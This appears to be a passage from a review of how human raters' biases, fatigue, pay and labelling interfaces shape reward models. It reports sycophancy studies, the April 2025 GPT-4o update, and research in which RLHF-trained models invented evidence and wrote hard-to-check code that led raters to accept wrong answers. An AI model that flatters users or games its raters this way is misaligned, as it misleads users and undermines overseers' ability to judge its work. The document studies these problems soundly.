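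Deleting pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often was only a partial remedy. On WebGPT it removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. It worked well on Stack, where the resulting language model gave shorter answers that did better in the evaluation.

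The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. Language models trained with this formula beat the model they started from about as often as those trained with real reward models. The win rates were 56% with the formula and 58% with a reward model on WebGPT, 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. Language models judged the answers in place of people, and they may have favoured length themselves. But choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model brought no significant gain on WebGPT or RLCD, so they were not judging on length alone. The length formula seems to have made answers more descriptive as well as longer. These experiments all used 7-billion-parameter models that are now long out of date.

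### Agreement with the user

Raters can also see whether an answer agrees with the person who asked. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of the Anthropic dataset that SEAL later examined. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features. A regression on those features correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

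Each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped. These labels therefore reward a model both for being right and for agreeing with the user, and the two conflict whenever the user is wrong.

In this dataset, the person choosing between the answers had also written the prompts, so they may have preferred answers that flattered them. In a second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and paired an answer that convincingly endorsed each one with an answer that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers, who hadn't written the prompts and had no internet access, judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was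 harder to recognise as false. Flattery can't explain this, because the answers were addressed to someone else. Presumably the raters found the false answer persuasive or held the misconception themselves.

The test was hard because the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions of each endorsing answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Ordinary answers would probably mislead people less often.

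The reward model used to train Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored an answer endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation. This may partly reflect a preference for detail, because a correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsing answer. But for the hardest misconceptions, the endorsing answer scored higher than the explained correction 45% of the time.

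The effect on trained models was mixed. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, which made the answers less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. Repeating users' mistakes became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the behaviour was present before that training began, so human preferences cannot be its only source.

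In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, ranging from networks trained only to predict text to released assistants. Models trained only to predict text seldom dropped a correct answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did drop correct answers. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This ties sycophancy to the later stages of training, but it does not show that raters' preferences caused it, because those stages include imitation of example answers as well as preference training.

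### Current reward models

Developers have known about these biases for several years, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) still reports them in a study of five reward models, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The researchers mainly used questions with known answers, including school mathematics problems, so they could relate each bias to accuracy. Three of the five models came from the same training process applied to different underlying language models. Comparing those three shows how a bias varies with the underlying model, so some of the bias may not come from the raters.

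The list of features has also grown. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style biases, including length, the number of paragraphs, and exclamation marks, as in an answer that opens with "Sure!".

People do not always prefer longer, more heavily formatted answers. To test a method for reducing bias, *BiasReducer* (2026) searched a public collection of about 140,000 human preferences for cases where one answer was at least 30% longer than the other and at least as heavily formatted, but the person chose the shorter one. It used these cases to build a test of 1,000 pairs. A reward model that always favoured the longer answer would get every pair wrong.

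### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

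In the first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In the second, it said the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

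Unlike a hired rater, a user who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the person the answer flatters, and usually rates it straight away, before acting on any advice in it. The easiest thing for the user to judge is therefore how the answer makes them feel. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can tell immediately whether the reply is encouraging, but may need months to learn whether it was good advice.

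Before release, OpenAI's standard offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured it. OpenAI released the version because of the favourable results and later called that the wrong decision. It said that in future it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even where the evidence was qualitative.

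In Reason's terms, the missing evaluation was a latent condition. The user trial could not make up for it because it relied on much the same judgement as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The testers' impressions came from a different kind of evidence, but the release process did not specify how much weight they should carry.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and neither account reports an experiment that separates their effects. The episode illustrates how an organisation can overlook a shared error, but it doesn't show how much sycophancy a given amount of thumbs-up data produces.

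### Can training produce answers that fool the raters?

If raters reward answers that look right, training might make wrong answers look more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by measuring how well raters could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones before and after the model went through RLHF.

For a reading task, the researchers recruited 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each rater saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's chosen answer with an argument for it. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For a programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own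 tests. Raters in both tasks earned more money for correct decisions. The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset and did not tell raters which version of the model had produced an output.

The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model built from general human preferences and once with one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They had no suitable collection of judgements for programming. A pilot study had shown that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available. The results of these tests matched human verdicts nearly as well as one rater's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

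RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised the share of outputs that raters approved. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct, and the error rate is the share of all their judgements that were wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False positive rate, before and after | Error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
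| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. Depending on the condition, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the model was trained. The raters were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training.

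The outputs show how the raters went wrong. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. In one case it made up statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so raters relied on writing and running simple tests, which wrong programs often passed. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether answers were correct. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when wrong.

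### The re-examination and the reply

Many people took the study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the code, intending to build on the study. On the reading task, their trained models chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They traced this to missing information. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and estimated that, for about 86–88% of the questions, the software had cut so much that the model being trained could not have worked out the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage. Because they could not check whether the argument was true, training could make arguments sound better but hardly more accurate.

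Chandna and colleagues then corrected the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and made smaller changes, such as having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from about chance to more than 70% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had slipped while the reward went up.

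They also ran a version that kept the newer model but hid the passage again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking had disappeared. That definition is stricter than the original hypothesis, which required only that approval rise more than correctness. A model whose accuracy stays flat could still become more persuasive, and only a study with human raters would show whether this one had.

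In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. In the code for the programming experiment, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and that a limit on program length might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They said they would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

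Wen and his co-authors stood by their claim. They replied that common training software also cuts long texts, and that many companies cannot afford the computing power to avoid this. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper did not mention these choices, and that judges in the earlier research that inspired them had other ways to check an argument.

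The objection is convincing about the cause. A developer who wanted correct answers would not hide the text from both the model and its reward model, so the reading results cannot show what ordinary RLHF does or how large the effect would be there. The programming result is stronger evidence because passing a few easy tests is close to what the raters themselves checked, but nobody has rerun the experiment with the flaws fixed.

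Although the models were trained in a flawed way, the measurements of the raters are still informative. People who had the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds or more of the wrong answers from models trained to sound right. Their difficulty in judging the answers was real, and it fits what Hosking and colleagues found for assertive texts and what Sharma and colleagues found for hard misconceptions.

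The time limit probably made it harder for the raters to check the answers. At a typical reading speed of around 240 words a minute, a person can read about 700 words in three minutes, less than a fifth of a 5,000-token passage. But every rater on a given task had the same limit, before and after training, so the study does not measure the effect of time pressure. To measure it, the researchers would have had to give some raters three minutes and others half an hour with the same answers.

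## What do workload, time pressure and fatigue do to ratings?

Psychologists have often compared how people make the same decisions with more or less time, which Wen and colleagues did not do. People make more mistakes when they hurry. According to Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, few behavioural effects are as widespread, and insects and rodents show it too. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains that the tradeoff is unavoidable because evidence takes time to gather, so someone who answers early has less of it. People also differ in how much accuracy they give up for speed, so a rater who makes many errors may be just as able as a slower colleague who makes few.

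The drift-diffusion model, a standard mathematical account of such decisions, treats a choice between two answers as a running total of noisy evidence. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold, which lies at a distance a on either side of the starting point. If evidence for the correct answer builds up at an average rate v, and the noise has unit size, then

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

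average time = (a / v) × (2 × share correct − 1)

Raising the share of correct answers from 75% to 90% takes 3.2 times as long on average, and raising it to 99% multiplies the time by another 2.6. Harder items need more time for the same accuracy. Suppose a rater who gets 90% of ordinary pairs right meets some pairs for which the evidence builds up half as fast. If the rater keeps the same evidence thresholds for deciding, they spend only 25% longer on these pairs and get 75% of them right. Keeping accuracy at 90% would take four times as long as on an ordinary pair. A time limit that suits the average item can therefore be far too short for the hardest ones.

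Psychologists mostly use the model for decisions that take a second or two. A rater with ten spare minutes can also check the answer in other ways, such as opening the source or running the program, so these ratios are only a rough guide to rating.

### Long watches and rare targets

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces Mackworth's clock test to a British air force commission in 1943. Volunteers watched a pointer for two hours and missed roughly a sixth of its double steps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in each half hour after that. Even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for the full two hours without mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, describes an experiment in which people also responded more slowly to signals as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on.

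A rater who misses more problems as the hours pass may only have become less willing to flag them. *Beyond detection rate* raises this possibility about vigilance studies that report only detection rates. For example, if a rater's hits fall from 84% to 74% during a shift while false alarms fall from 5% to 2.3%, the rater's ability to tell problems from acceptable items (d′) stays at about 2.6. A developer who records only the misses cannot tell this rater from one who has stopped reading carefully.

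People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short session. In a 2005 image-search study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

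*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* gives the usual explanation, which is that people who seldom find anything give up sooner and inspect less of each image. Some of the misses may have a simpler cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions evidence that people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button and press it before they have finished looking, which would be a slip in Reason's terms.

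### Ten thousand outputs, a hundred of them harmful

Suppose a rater reviews 10,000 outputs and 100 of them are harmful, the same 1% rate as in the experiment. With a miss rate of 30%, the rater misses 30 harmful outputs. If harmful outputs made up half of the queue, the miss rate of 7% would leave only 7 of the same 100 undetected, so the other 23 misses occur because harmful outputs are rare.

To make harmful outputs that common, the developer would have to add 9,800 known harmful examples, which would nearly double the work. False alarms would probably rise too. Suppose the rater originally flags 1% of the harmless outputs, or 99. If d′ stays the same and the rater cuts misses from 30% to 7% by flagging more readily, false alarms will rise to about 8.5% of the harmless outputs, or 840. The rater then catches 23 more harmful outputs but raises about 740 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile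 if each miss is dangerous and a second person can clear the false alarms quickly.

The 30% miss rate comes from pictures, so it doesn't establish the rate for text. Mackworth's results apply even less to rating, because his signals vanished in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this contrast between vigilance experiments and screening, where the image stays in view until the expert moves on. Text stays on the screen too, so a rater whose attention wanders can go back and reread.

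The prevalence effect applies more closely to safety review, because searchers and raters both decide when they have looked enough. A rater who has passed 200 harmless answers in a row has good reason to skim the next one. But a searcher looks for a known object that is either present or absent, while a rater has to judge whether a passage is harmful, which can be unclear. Harm can also be obvious from the first line of an answer, so the effect probably matters most when the fault is small and hard to spot, such as one dangerous step in a long set of instructions or one wrong line in a program. It matters little for ordinary preference comparisons, where raters must choose between answers every time and have no rare target to find.

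### What researchers have measured in labelling

Direct evidence about tired raters is scarce. In the 2023 workshop paper *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study that had tried to measure how fatigue affects feedback for reinforcement learning. They pointed instead to survey research, where respondents answered very differently late in a long task, and to "straightlining", which means choosing the same option repeatedly whatever the question. They also noted that if everyone sees the items in the same order, fatigue will mostly damage the labels of the later ones.

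Some of the closest experimental evidence concerns the order of items. In *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to sort about twenty tweets about hurricanes into categories. They focused on the rarest category, tweets about people affected by the disaster. One sequence had three of these tweets, two close together near the start and one at the end. Workers mislabelled the first 32% of the time, the second 18% and the third 48%. The researchers rotated the three tweets through these positions, so an unusually difficult tweet cannot explain the result.

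The third error rate differed from the average of the other two at p = 0.03, with 44 responses. The long gap also came at the end of the task, so this sequence alone cannot separate forgetting from tiredness, although twenty tweets is a short task. When the three tweets were evenly spaced, the error rates were 13%, 25% and 18%, with no clear trend. Pandey and colleagues attribute the late errors to forgetting a category and call them slips, though forgetting is closer to what Reason called a lapse.

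A smaller trial with three graduate students and 800 tweets gave a similar result. The longer a category had been absent, the fewer students recognised it when it came back. However, there were few long gaps, and one student agreed poorly with the other two throughout. Pandey and colleagues left workload and time pressure for later work, so their results support reminding raters of rare categories but do not show how long a shift should be.

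*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, a master's thesis, used simulated annotators to test software that chooses who should label each item. The annotators made fewer errors when the software took account of their mood and fatigue as well as their past accuracy. The simulation assumed that fatigue worsened their performance by 2% in one set of runs and 4% in another. The thesis therefore shows that such software could use an effect of fatigue if it existed in people.

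Two studies with real people measured workload. In *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026), 25 people played a two-minute shooting game, then used a recording of their play to label how aroused they had felt. In one condition they labelled the whole recording. In the others they labelled only the clips in which a model predicted their arousal would change, and software filled in the remaining labels.

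Participants reported lower mental and physical load when labelling short clips than with full labelling, but only if they could watch each clip before labelling it. Of the 25 participants, 16 chose that version as the best. Without the preview, the short clips helped little, probably because people had to work out what was happening while they labelled it. The researchers also took people's full recordings, kept only the selected parts and filled in the gaps. The result correlated with the original at about 0.69, a moderate loss of detail, though there was no outside standard of accuracy because only the players knew what they had felt. A developer who cuts long conversations into fragments to save raters' time might see the same problem.

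*Assisting annotators of wearable activity recognition datasets through automated sensor-based suggestions* (Günthermann, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) did have an outside standard. Participants had 20 minutes to label about 12 hours of sensor readings and body-camera images, marking when the wearer was walking, cycling, on a train and so on. Everyone did this once with assistance and once without, in a balanced order and on different recordings. The assistance slowed the playback near likely changes of activity and suggested a label.

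The researchers scored the labels against a careful reference version using F1, which combines the share of a person's labels that were right with the share of each activity that the person found. Across the 31 people they analysed, assistance raised the score from 0.69 to 0.77, a gain of 11% (p = 0.016). It also slowed work by 20%, though this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

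Participants, however, said that the assistance had made them faster but had made little difference to the quality of their labels. Their scores on the NASA Task Load Index were consistent with this belief. One group's average workload fell from 52 without assistance to 40 with it, while the other group, which had assistance first, rose from 42 to 53 when it was removed. Günthermann and colleagues suggest that people may expect automation to save time, and may remember the wrong suggestions they corrected better than the ones that helped.

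The researchers explain the measured effect by saying that people without assistance skipped through the material, while the interruptions made the others look at it. The sessions were short and the groups small. Whether such help is worth having for other reasons is a separate question. A developer who had relied on a questionnaire would have misjudged both speed and quality. How hard the work feels, how long it takes and how good the labels are can change in different directions, so a developer has to measure each one.

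### The conditions raters work under

These experiments lasted minutes, but paid raters may do similar work all day. Workers whose interviews SlashGear relayed described unrealistic time limits, and reporting summarised by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describes low pay, insecure contracts, high daily volumes, little mental-health support and pressure to keep working while distressed. Some companies that supply raters charge their clients far more than they pay the workers. Most of this evidence comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Public sources rarely show whether the same people also compare answers for preference training, or what they read before doing so.

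Working conditions vary widely between annotation jobs. *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a project in which students interviewed people at Scale AI and at Turkopticon, an organisation run by workers. Turkopticon told the students about a worker who had to classify images of suicide without warning, guidance or a chance to consent. Workers who depend on the income often feel unable to refuse such a task, which may be the best paid available. One of the students, Zach Robertson, then took a job writing difficult questions for ChatGPT and earned $100 an hour, whereas he had read that some contractors elsewhere earned $1 to $2.

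Raters paid a piece rate earn less per hour when they take longer over each item. In the drift-diffusion example, a rater who slowed down enough to go from 75% to 90% correct would earn less than a third as much per hour. Pandey and colleagues' crowdworkers earned $0.15 per task on a platform that also tracked workers' reputations and removed those who behaved oddly. Such monitoring can catch workers who click at random, but it gives the rest little reason to be more accurate than they need to be to avoid being flagged. If the monitoring also counts items per hour, even salaried raters have a reason to rush.

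### The hypothesis of rater state bias

Hurried raters make mistakes, but those mistakes need not all favour the same kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strain could consistently shift raters' preferences in one direction. Their hypothesis concerns changes within one person, whereas researchers have long studied lasting differences between raters, such as their politics or culture. A rater who has spent weeks on distressing material, for example, may come to prefer different answers than they did before.

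Strain from distressing content could affect preference ratings in two ways. Raters could carry it over from safety labelling into preference work, in which case their choices should differ after safety labelling assignments. Or the preference work could itself contain distressing prompts, such as ones about abuse or self-harm, in which case choices should drift within a session as those prompts accumulate.

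Shared working conditions would make bias in the ratings harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, each rater gives one label, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 labels are worth about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes any estimate of the bias far less certain, though it doesn't increase the average bias. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters, and 0.1 is only an illustration.

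Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user without conditions and put off practical advice. They make five predictions:

- The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating answers.
- A model trained on their labels shows this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
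- Models trained with different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma.
- On prompts from distressed users, an affected model spends much more of its answer on validation than on coping strategies or sources of help.
- When a prompt could call for either refusal or support, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, an affected model leans towards support and away from formulaic refusals.

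The proposed audit looks for this pattern using 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures features such as how early the first validating sentence appears and the ratio of validating to redirecting sentences. For the trauma and loneliness prompts, the auditors also compare the models' answers with people's replies on peer-support forums.

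A planned pilot would apply these measures to three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. This model is a poor test of the hypothesis because GPT-4o, rather than human raters, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot as a check on whether the measures work and say it cannot show whether raters' state had any effect.

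An audit of outputs has a more general weakness, because a model that is warm towards grieving users and brisk with factual questions may be doing what its developer asked for. The audit compares the predicted pattern with a model that becomes equally warm everywhere, which few developers would want. The direction of the predicted bias is also uncertain. The argument draws on attachment theory, which holds that people in distress seek closeness and safety, but an exhausted rater might just as easily become numb and prefer the shorter answer.

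Only the prediction about exposure concerns the raters themselves, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Strain among people who label harmful content is well documented, but its effect on preference labels is still conjecture.

### Breaks, queues, pay and records

Some laboratory evidence suggests that breaks help. The review of vigilance research describes an improvement after an interruption 40 minutes into a watch, but the labelling experiments above did not test the effect of breaks. A pause about every half hour is a reasonable starting point for people who review mostly harmless material, since the performance of Mackworth's volunteers had already declined by then. A developer would have to find the best interval by trial.

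It is hard to improve people's detection of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven changes that Wolfe's group made to the task. Forcing people to respond more slowly, having two people search together and mixing in other targets that were common all failed to raise the detection of rare ones. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. Since forced slowing did not help, longer time limits may do little for a safety reviewer who has already decided that there is nothing to find.

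The equivalent for raters is to seed the queue with test items whose correct labels are known and to tell raters promptly how they did. The evidence on seeding is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from inserted trials, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did no better than having two people read every image. Having two raters check every output is expensive, but in the example of 10,000 outputs it would cut the misses from 30 to 9 if the raters missed items independently. They probably would not, since both would face the same rare targets and might skim the same dull passages.

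Seeded items also let a developer estimate hits and false alarms continuously, so they are useful even if they don't improve detection. They need to cover every category, including rare ones that raters may have forgotten. But each harmful test item adds to the distressing material raters read, so a developer has to weigh better detection against exposure. Using milder examples or showing the items in short bursts would limit the harm.

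The evidence on pay is mostly indirect, and none of the labelling studies above compared piece rates with hourly pay. With hourly pay, raters don't directly lose money by taking more care. In Günthermann and colleagues' study, the assisted participants produced better labels but would have earned about a fifth less on a piece rate. Hourly pay achieves little, though, if a strict time limit per task remains. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards for different targets were unequal, but rarity still affected detection more than reward did. A bonus for each harmful item found might work similarly, although it could also encourage raters to flag everything.

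The harm to workers is reason enough to limit their exposure to disturbing content, even without evidence that it affects data quality. The Stanford students recommended telling workers in advance what a task contains, letting them move to less toxic projects, offering support, and blurring graphic images. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that fair pay, psychological support and limits on exposure may also make the labels more reliable. Blurring could make labels less reliable if it hides details that a rater needs, so a developer should check accuracy before and after introducing it.

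Logging is the cheapest of these measures, and without it a developer cannot tell whether the others work. A useful record would include the time spent on each item, its position in the session, the time since the last break and the share of recent items that were distressing. Managers who use these records to discipline slow raters will create time pressure.

The records also make a bias much easier to detect. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, strain shifts preferences by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the labels. Without the records, a developer can only compare the mixed labels with a set from unstrained raters. The two sets differ by 3 points, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 4,350 independent labels from each. If the developer knows which labels came from strained raters, the difference to detect is the full 15 points, which requires only about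 170 labels of each kind.

Even then, raters may receive different material late in the day. To rule that out, a developer could show each of a few hundred pairs of answers to some raters early in a shift and to others late, assigning the raters at random. Any consistent difference between the early and late labels would then be due to the time in the shift rather than the pairs.

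## How much do the question, the order and the screen change the rating?

Random assignment can isolate the effects of both the screen and the time in a shift. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed people the same posts in different layouts and trained a separate model on the labels from each layout. They call the effect of the collection method on the labels, and on the models trained with them, "annotation sensitivity".

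### The same posts on five screens

The researchers took 3,000 English tweets from an existing collection and recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
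|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators assigned the fewest labels of both kinds when they used the single screen. Those who labeled the whole batch for hate speech before moving on to the other label assigned a quarter more hate speech labels than those who used the single screen, although the tweets and definitions were the same.

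Kern and colleagues offer two explanations for the low figures on the single screen, which they suspect is the most common layout in practice. People may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two labels side by side may have made them focus on how the labels differ. The instructions could also have contributed. According to them, some tweets contain both hate speech and offensive language, but they defined offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements for hate speech, so someone who took the definition literally would never tick both boxes.

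Question order also affected the labels. In three of the four comparisons between the split layouts, a label was less common when people were asked about it second. Jacob Beck and colleagues found a larger effect in an earlier experiment, which Kern and colleagues summarise. People labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. But they labelled more tweets as offensive on the single screen (40.0%) than in either split version (35.4% and 33.8%), the opposite of the later result. Because the effect of layout varies between experiments, a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed percentage.

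The researchers then trained a separate model on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a language model from 2018 that was still widely used for classification. They tested each model on labels from all five layouts combined and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on posts with and without the label. The differences were small. The models for offensive language scored between 77.2% and 80.2%, with the single-screen model lowest, and the models for hate speech scored between 68.1% and 70.4%.

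The models' individual predictions differed more than you would expect from these scores. The four offensive-language models trained on split layouts had agreement of 0.86 to 0.90 with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with the single-screen model was only 0.68 to 0.75. Random differences between annotators should have affected all five models about equally, so the single screen probably caused a systematic difference.

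The screen layout that annotators use to label test data can also change a model's measured performance. Models that detect offensive language scored lower on test labels from people who had already labeled the whole batch for hate speech than on labels from people who judged offensive language first. Kern and colleagues suspect that people were tired or bored by the second pass, but they did not test this.

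Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, cite this experiment as an example of split screens improving training data. The results don't establish this, because the experiment had no independent standard for the correct labels and the extra hate speech labels may have been mistakes. Eckman and Kreuter also worked on the original experiment, whose paper concludes that no layout was clearly the best. It recommends using several layouts so that the quirks of one don't affect the whole dataset.

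### What survey researchers already knew

Eckman and colleagues argue more broadly that survey methodology already explains why such effects occur. Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, retrieving relevant information, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to the available answers. A rater who compares two chatbot answers goes through similar steps and can go wrong at any of them. They may misunderstand "helpful", forget a detail of the prompt, weigh the evidence poorly, or find that no button matches their opinion.

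Beck makes the same comparison in his thesis, which describes annotation as a structured task with a stimulus and fixed response options. But a survey asks many different questions, usually about the respondent, whereas a labelling job asks much the same question about hundreds of items. The repetition gives order effects more chances to build up.

People who find a survey demanding often settle for an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Eye-tracking studies show that people do not read every option in a tick-all-that-apply list. A separate yes-or-no question for each option makes them consider each one, but it also encourages acquiescence, the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. Some of the extra labels from the split screens could therefore come from acquiescence rather than closer reading.

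Wording can change answers even when two questions seem equivalent. Kern and colleagues note that asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television produces different results from asking whether it should "allow" them. Eckman and colleagues recommend plain wording at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, with any definition placed in the question itself because people seldom open links to definitions. They note that the labelling screen for InstructGPT put additional information for three questions behind links or pop-ups. They knew of no research testing these recommendations on labelling tasks. Eckman (2025) nevertheless advises simplifying the instructions and testing both the instructions and the screen before use.

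Previous items can also change a judgement. A mildly hateful post may seem harmless after a very hateful one (a contrast effect), or it may seem worse (an assimilation effect). *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports one annotator's impression of a contrast effect: after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next text a lower subjectivity score. Beck and colleagues found in 2024 that annotators became less likely to flag tweets as a session went on. They could not tell from their experiment whether the annotators were tired, had become used to the material or had changed their standard.

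Eckman and colleagues suggest showing each rater the items in a different random order. This stops order effects from consistently favouring the same items, so the effects remain but behave more like random error. Random ordering conflicts with active learning, in which software chooses the next item by how much the model would learn from it. Such software could show a rater several similar, difficult items in a row without accounting for how each one affects the judgement of the next.

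What raters have in mind when they begin can also affect their ratings. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared a control group of 44 people with a group of 60 in a condition meant to draw on their lived experience. The lived-experience group gave higher average harm ratings (3.12 against 2.78, p = 0.029), and their ratings of the same item varied more. Part of the extra variation may be an artefact, because about 20 people rated each item in that group and only about 15 in the control group, and the measure of variation tends to be lower with fewer raters. The difference in average ratings does not have this problem.

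### What each answer format asks of the rater

The answer format determines both what the rater has to do and what a developer can learn from the result.

| Format | What the rater has to do | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Score, such as 1 to 7 | Keep to the same standard from one answer to the next | Which of two answers with equal scores is better |
| Choice between two answers | Compare the answers with each other | How much better the winner is, and whether either is any good |
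| Ranking of several answers | Keep many comparisons consistent | The size of the gaps between answers |
| Marked passages | Find each fault and decide where it starts and ends | How much the faults matter to the answer as a whole |
| "Cannot tell" | Recognise the limits of one's own judgement | Which answer is better |

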